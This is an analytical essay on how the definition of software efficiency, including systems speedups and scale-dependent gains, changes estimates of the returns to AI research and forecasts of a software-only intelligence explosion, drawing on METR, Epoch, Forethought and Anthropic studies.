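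The meaning of algorithmic efficiency can shift even within one paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, which excludes faster kernels. But its example, the 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2, is apparently Whitfill's figure, which includes them. That fall works out to 2.5× a year, compared with 1.6–1.7× from the reduction in operations alone. The paper later discusses kernel efficiency among the algorithms that AI might improve, then calibrates its model with the usual 3× a year, which excludes kernels.

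Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classify FlashAttention as an algorithmic advance that helps at every scale. They calculate the compute used in training as active parameters multiplied by training steps. FlashAttention changes neither, so by this formula its gain should be 1×. For sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, they switch to time. A sparse model matched one with twice as many parameters, and each of its training steps took 0.55 units of time instead of 1.33. They multiply the two ratios:

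2 × 1.33 / 0.55 ≈ 4.8×

A larger model normally takes longer per step, so this product probably counts part of the gain twice. Any forecast that uses such a figure will have the same error.

### The returns-to-research parameter

The definition of software matters most in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whether this can happen depends largely on a number called the returns to research, r. If doubling the total research effort to date doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

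A standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones explains why 1 is the threshold. Let A be software efficiency and R the current research effort. The growth rate of A is

growth rate = R^λ × A^(−β)

λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. For steady growth, the two effects must cancel. If g_R and g_A are the growth rates of R and A, this means λ × g_R = β × g_A, so

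r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Then R is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

For example, let λ be 1 and the first doubling of efficiency take 8 months. With r = 2, the next doublings take 5.7, 4 and 2.8 months, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 27 months. In practice, some physical limit would prevent this. With r = 1, every doubling takes 8 months. With r = 0.5, the next ones take 16 and 32 months, and progress keeps slowing.

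Whether doubling A doubles research effort depends on what A includes. A kernel that doubles the tokens each chip generates lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on its existing chips. The Muon optimiser reduces only the compute needed for training, so it can't directly increase the number of researchers, though it can help by making the next model more capable. Chip-hours are therefore a better unit than operations for estimating the number of AI researchers, and the calculation should include systems speedups.

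### How the estimate of r depends on the software rate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calibrates a version of this model in which better software produces more capable AI researchers. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × a × b > 1

Here b is the capability gained from better software, and a is the extra research that more capable AI makes possible. The paper measures capability in Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) points, the common scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It puts b at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. It assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The condition then requires a to be at least 1 / 6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

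The actual figure seems lower. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive by 2026, and the company's models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025. That is a compounded productivity gain of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). The paper considers the fourfold estimate very likely too high and concludes that the present feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

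The table repeats this calculation with other rates of software progress. It keeps the paper's assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Software progress per year | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (the same, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 4.05× (3× plus systems speedups of 1.35×) | 1.27 | 12% |
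| 10× (Anson Ho's guess for all training) | 2.10 | 7% |

Adding systems speedups lowers the requirement from 15% to 12%, which is still above 9%. Using Ho's guess of 10× a year lowers it to 7%, which reverses the paper's conclusion. The result therefore depends more on which published rate is used than on whether systems speedups are counted.

The estimate of r also depends on how fast research effort is assumed to grow. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while software still improves threefold, r falls to 0.68. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

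### When part of the software has a ceiling

An r of 1.27 would imply an explosion in the simple version of the model, where A feeds directly back into research effort. But the part of r that comes from systems speedups can't last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the likely result as a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the software quickly until that part approaches its ceiling or the other parts account for most of the cost.

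By Amdahl's law, if two processes use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, the total gain cannot exceed 2×. Further research on that process eventually adds almost nothing to the total gain, however capable the AI has become.

A capped gain can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose a one-time improvement in serving software permanently lets the same chips do k times as much AI research. In the model, this multiplies the growth rate by k^λ at every level of A. With k = 10 and λ = 0.5, a decade of software progress would take about three years. But r stays the same, so the gain doesn't affect whether progress accelerates or fizzles out.

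Research also needs chips for experiments, and many economists expect a chip shortage to slow automated research. Systems speedups ease that shortage too, because faster training code lets the same chips run more experiments. A new training recipe helps experiments only if it works at the scale where researchers run them.

A forecaster should therefore count systems speedups as a temporary boost to research effort and exclude them from the rate used to estimate r. Including them in that rate treats a limited gain as a permanent change in how much progress speeds up further progress.

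### When the gain depends on larger runs

Scale-dependent gains also complicate the estimate of r, because they can grow without new discoveries as training runs get larger. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to show the size of the effect. Between 2017 and 2025, the saving in operations grew by 21,400× if training runs grew as they actually did, but by only 155× if runs stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations.

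These totals correspond to 3.5× and 1.9× a year. If research effort tripled each year, r is 1.13 in the first case and 0.57 in the second, so the correction alone moves r from above the threshold to below it. Almost all of the 155× comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and very little comes from the years since. The totals rely on the same long extrapolation as before.

The correction could be larger still. The experiments used a constant 2× saving for mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale. It was 7× at 10²² operations in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. Other gains shrink with scale. Forethought cites another study in which filtering the training text helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

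On this evidence, Anson Ho concludes in the 2026 essay from Epoch AI that an explosion without more chips looks less likely, though he doesn't think the bottleneck rules one out. He still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. AI researchers might find methods that greatly improve results with the same number of operations, or build better training tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how strongly gains from data depend on scale.

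Forethought gives an argument in the other direction. If each increase in scale makes new algorithms worth finding, past discoveries are a poor guide to how many remain. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² operations might use methods that nobody can recognise as useful at 10²⁷. This is possible, but it undermines an already weak estimate of r without providing another, so it supports wider uncertainty more than it supports a high value.

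Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Because time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. The model excludes a software-only explosion by assumption, so its results are not evidence against one.

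The distinctions also matter for limits on training runs. Forethought cites a proposed treaty that would cap runs at 10²⁴ operations. Under such a cap, systems speedups make a permitted run cheaper and quicker, but only operation savings make it more capable. If those savings are 3× a year, a capped run after five years would match a run 243 times as large that used the old methods. At 1.9× a year, it would match one about 24 times as large. Forethought therefore expects a cap to work better than the usual rate would imply, and to leave less need for controls on algorithmic research.

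### Does AI automate systems work first?

There is good reason to expect AI to speed up systems work before it speeds up the design of new models. An engineer can time a new kernel in seconds and compare its output with the old one's. Testing a new architecture requires training runs, perhaps large ones, because many ideas that help small models fail at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this argument from first principles, naming inference as an area where checking takes few resources and architectures as one where it takes many. If that is right, the first large gains from automated research will come from systems work, where the total possible gain is smallest.

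The best-known successes fit this expectation. Three of the four AI-assisted speedrun records described earlier were wholly or partly systems speedups. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, has worked on practical optimisation problems of the same kind. But METR warns that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that developers mostly report successes.

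Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, on a task in which Claude speeds up training code, the speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. How to classify this gain depends on what Claude is allowed to change. If the chip, the number format and the number of operations are all fixed, the whole gain must come from utilisation. The original program could then have run at no more than 1/52 of peak speed, or 1.9%, which is a tenth of the utilisation OpenAI achieved with GPT-3. If Claude may also change the number format or the training method, the figure would mix systems speedups with other gains.

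On either reading, the trend shows a large improvement in Claude's ability to fix slow or wasteful code. It can't be used to forecast gains in frontier training, where skilled engineers have already made the easy improvements.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which starts from well-tuned code. It is the budget at which an agent improves a program exactly as much as human experts would with the same money. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The measure assumes that an agent runs out of ideas sooner than people do.

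METR first estimated the human labor needed to improve the NanoGPT speedrun record. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones model, that implies a β near zero and therefore a very high r. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

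Six AI models then started from record 78, with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times, because random variation made many of them look better than they were. The reruns showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

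| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon changes about a hundredfold with the assumed cost of human work, so the speedups are more informative than the dollar figures. METR estimates the cost of all human work on the race at about $250,000, so a horizon of $3,300 is small by comparison. This comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because their budgets include chip time, which made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, while the human figure covers only labour. The human figure also omits the outside research that contributors drew on, and METR did not test people and agents working together.

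The agents' improvements don't support the idea that systems work comes first. Of the savings METR lists for the two best models, only one sizable saving is purely a systems speedup. GPT-5.5 studied its own logs and found a faster way to load training text, which saved 0.4%, roughly a tenth of the listed total. The race's maintainer liked this change best. Most of the other savings came from adjusting schedules, shortening attention windows or freezing parts of the model near the end. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the target loss.

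Speedruns are a weak test of the theory, because an attempt takes under two minutes and a new training schedule is almost as quick to check as a new kernel. The difference is far greater at the frontier. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training before seeing the effect of a new pre-training method.

### No sustained doubling at Anthropic

The 52× figure should also be compared with Anthropic's September 2026 report that it had found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. By this measure, an acceleration counts only if it is at least twofold, lasts, and comes from AI rather than from more staff or chips. A much faster program can meet none of these conditions.

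Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose progress is measured by effective compute, which grows 12× a year because compute grows 4× and software improves 3×. Doubling that pace means two years' growth in one, or 144×. If compute still grew 4×, software would have to improve 36× in a year instead of 3×.

Systems speedups could contribute little towards meeting Anthropic's yardstick. If AI raised a laboratory's utilisation from 40% to 100% within a year, effective compute would grow 30× that year instead of 12×. That is an acceleration of 37% on a logarithmic scale, and it would end when utilisation stopped rising. So AI could automate kernel work completely without meeting the yardstick.

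The finding doesn't prove that AI contributes little to research, because an acceleration of 50% would not count, nor would a doubling that lasted only a few months. METR also notes that capability-based measures lag behind the research, because an improvement becomes visible only after a developer has trained a model with it.
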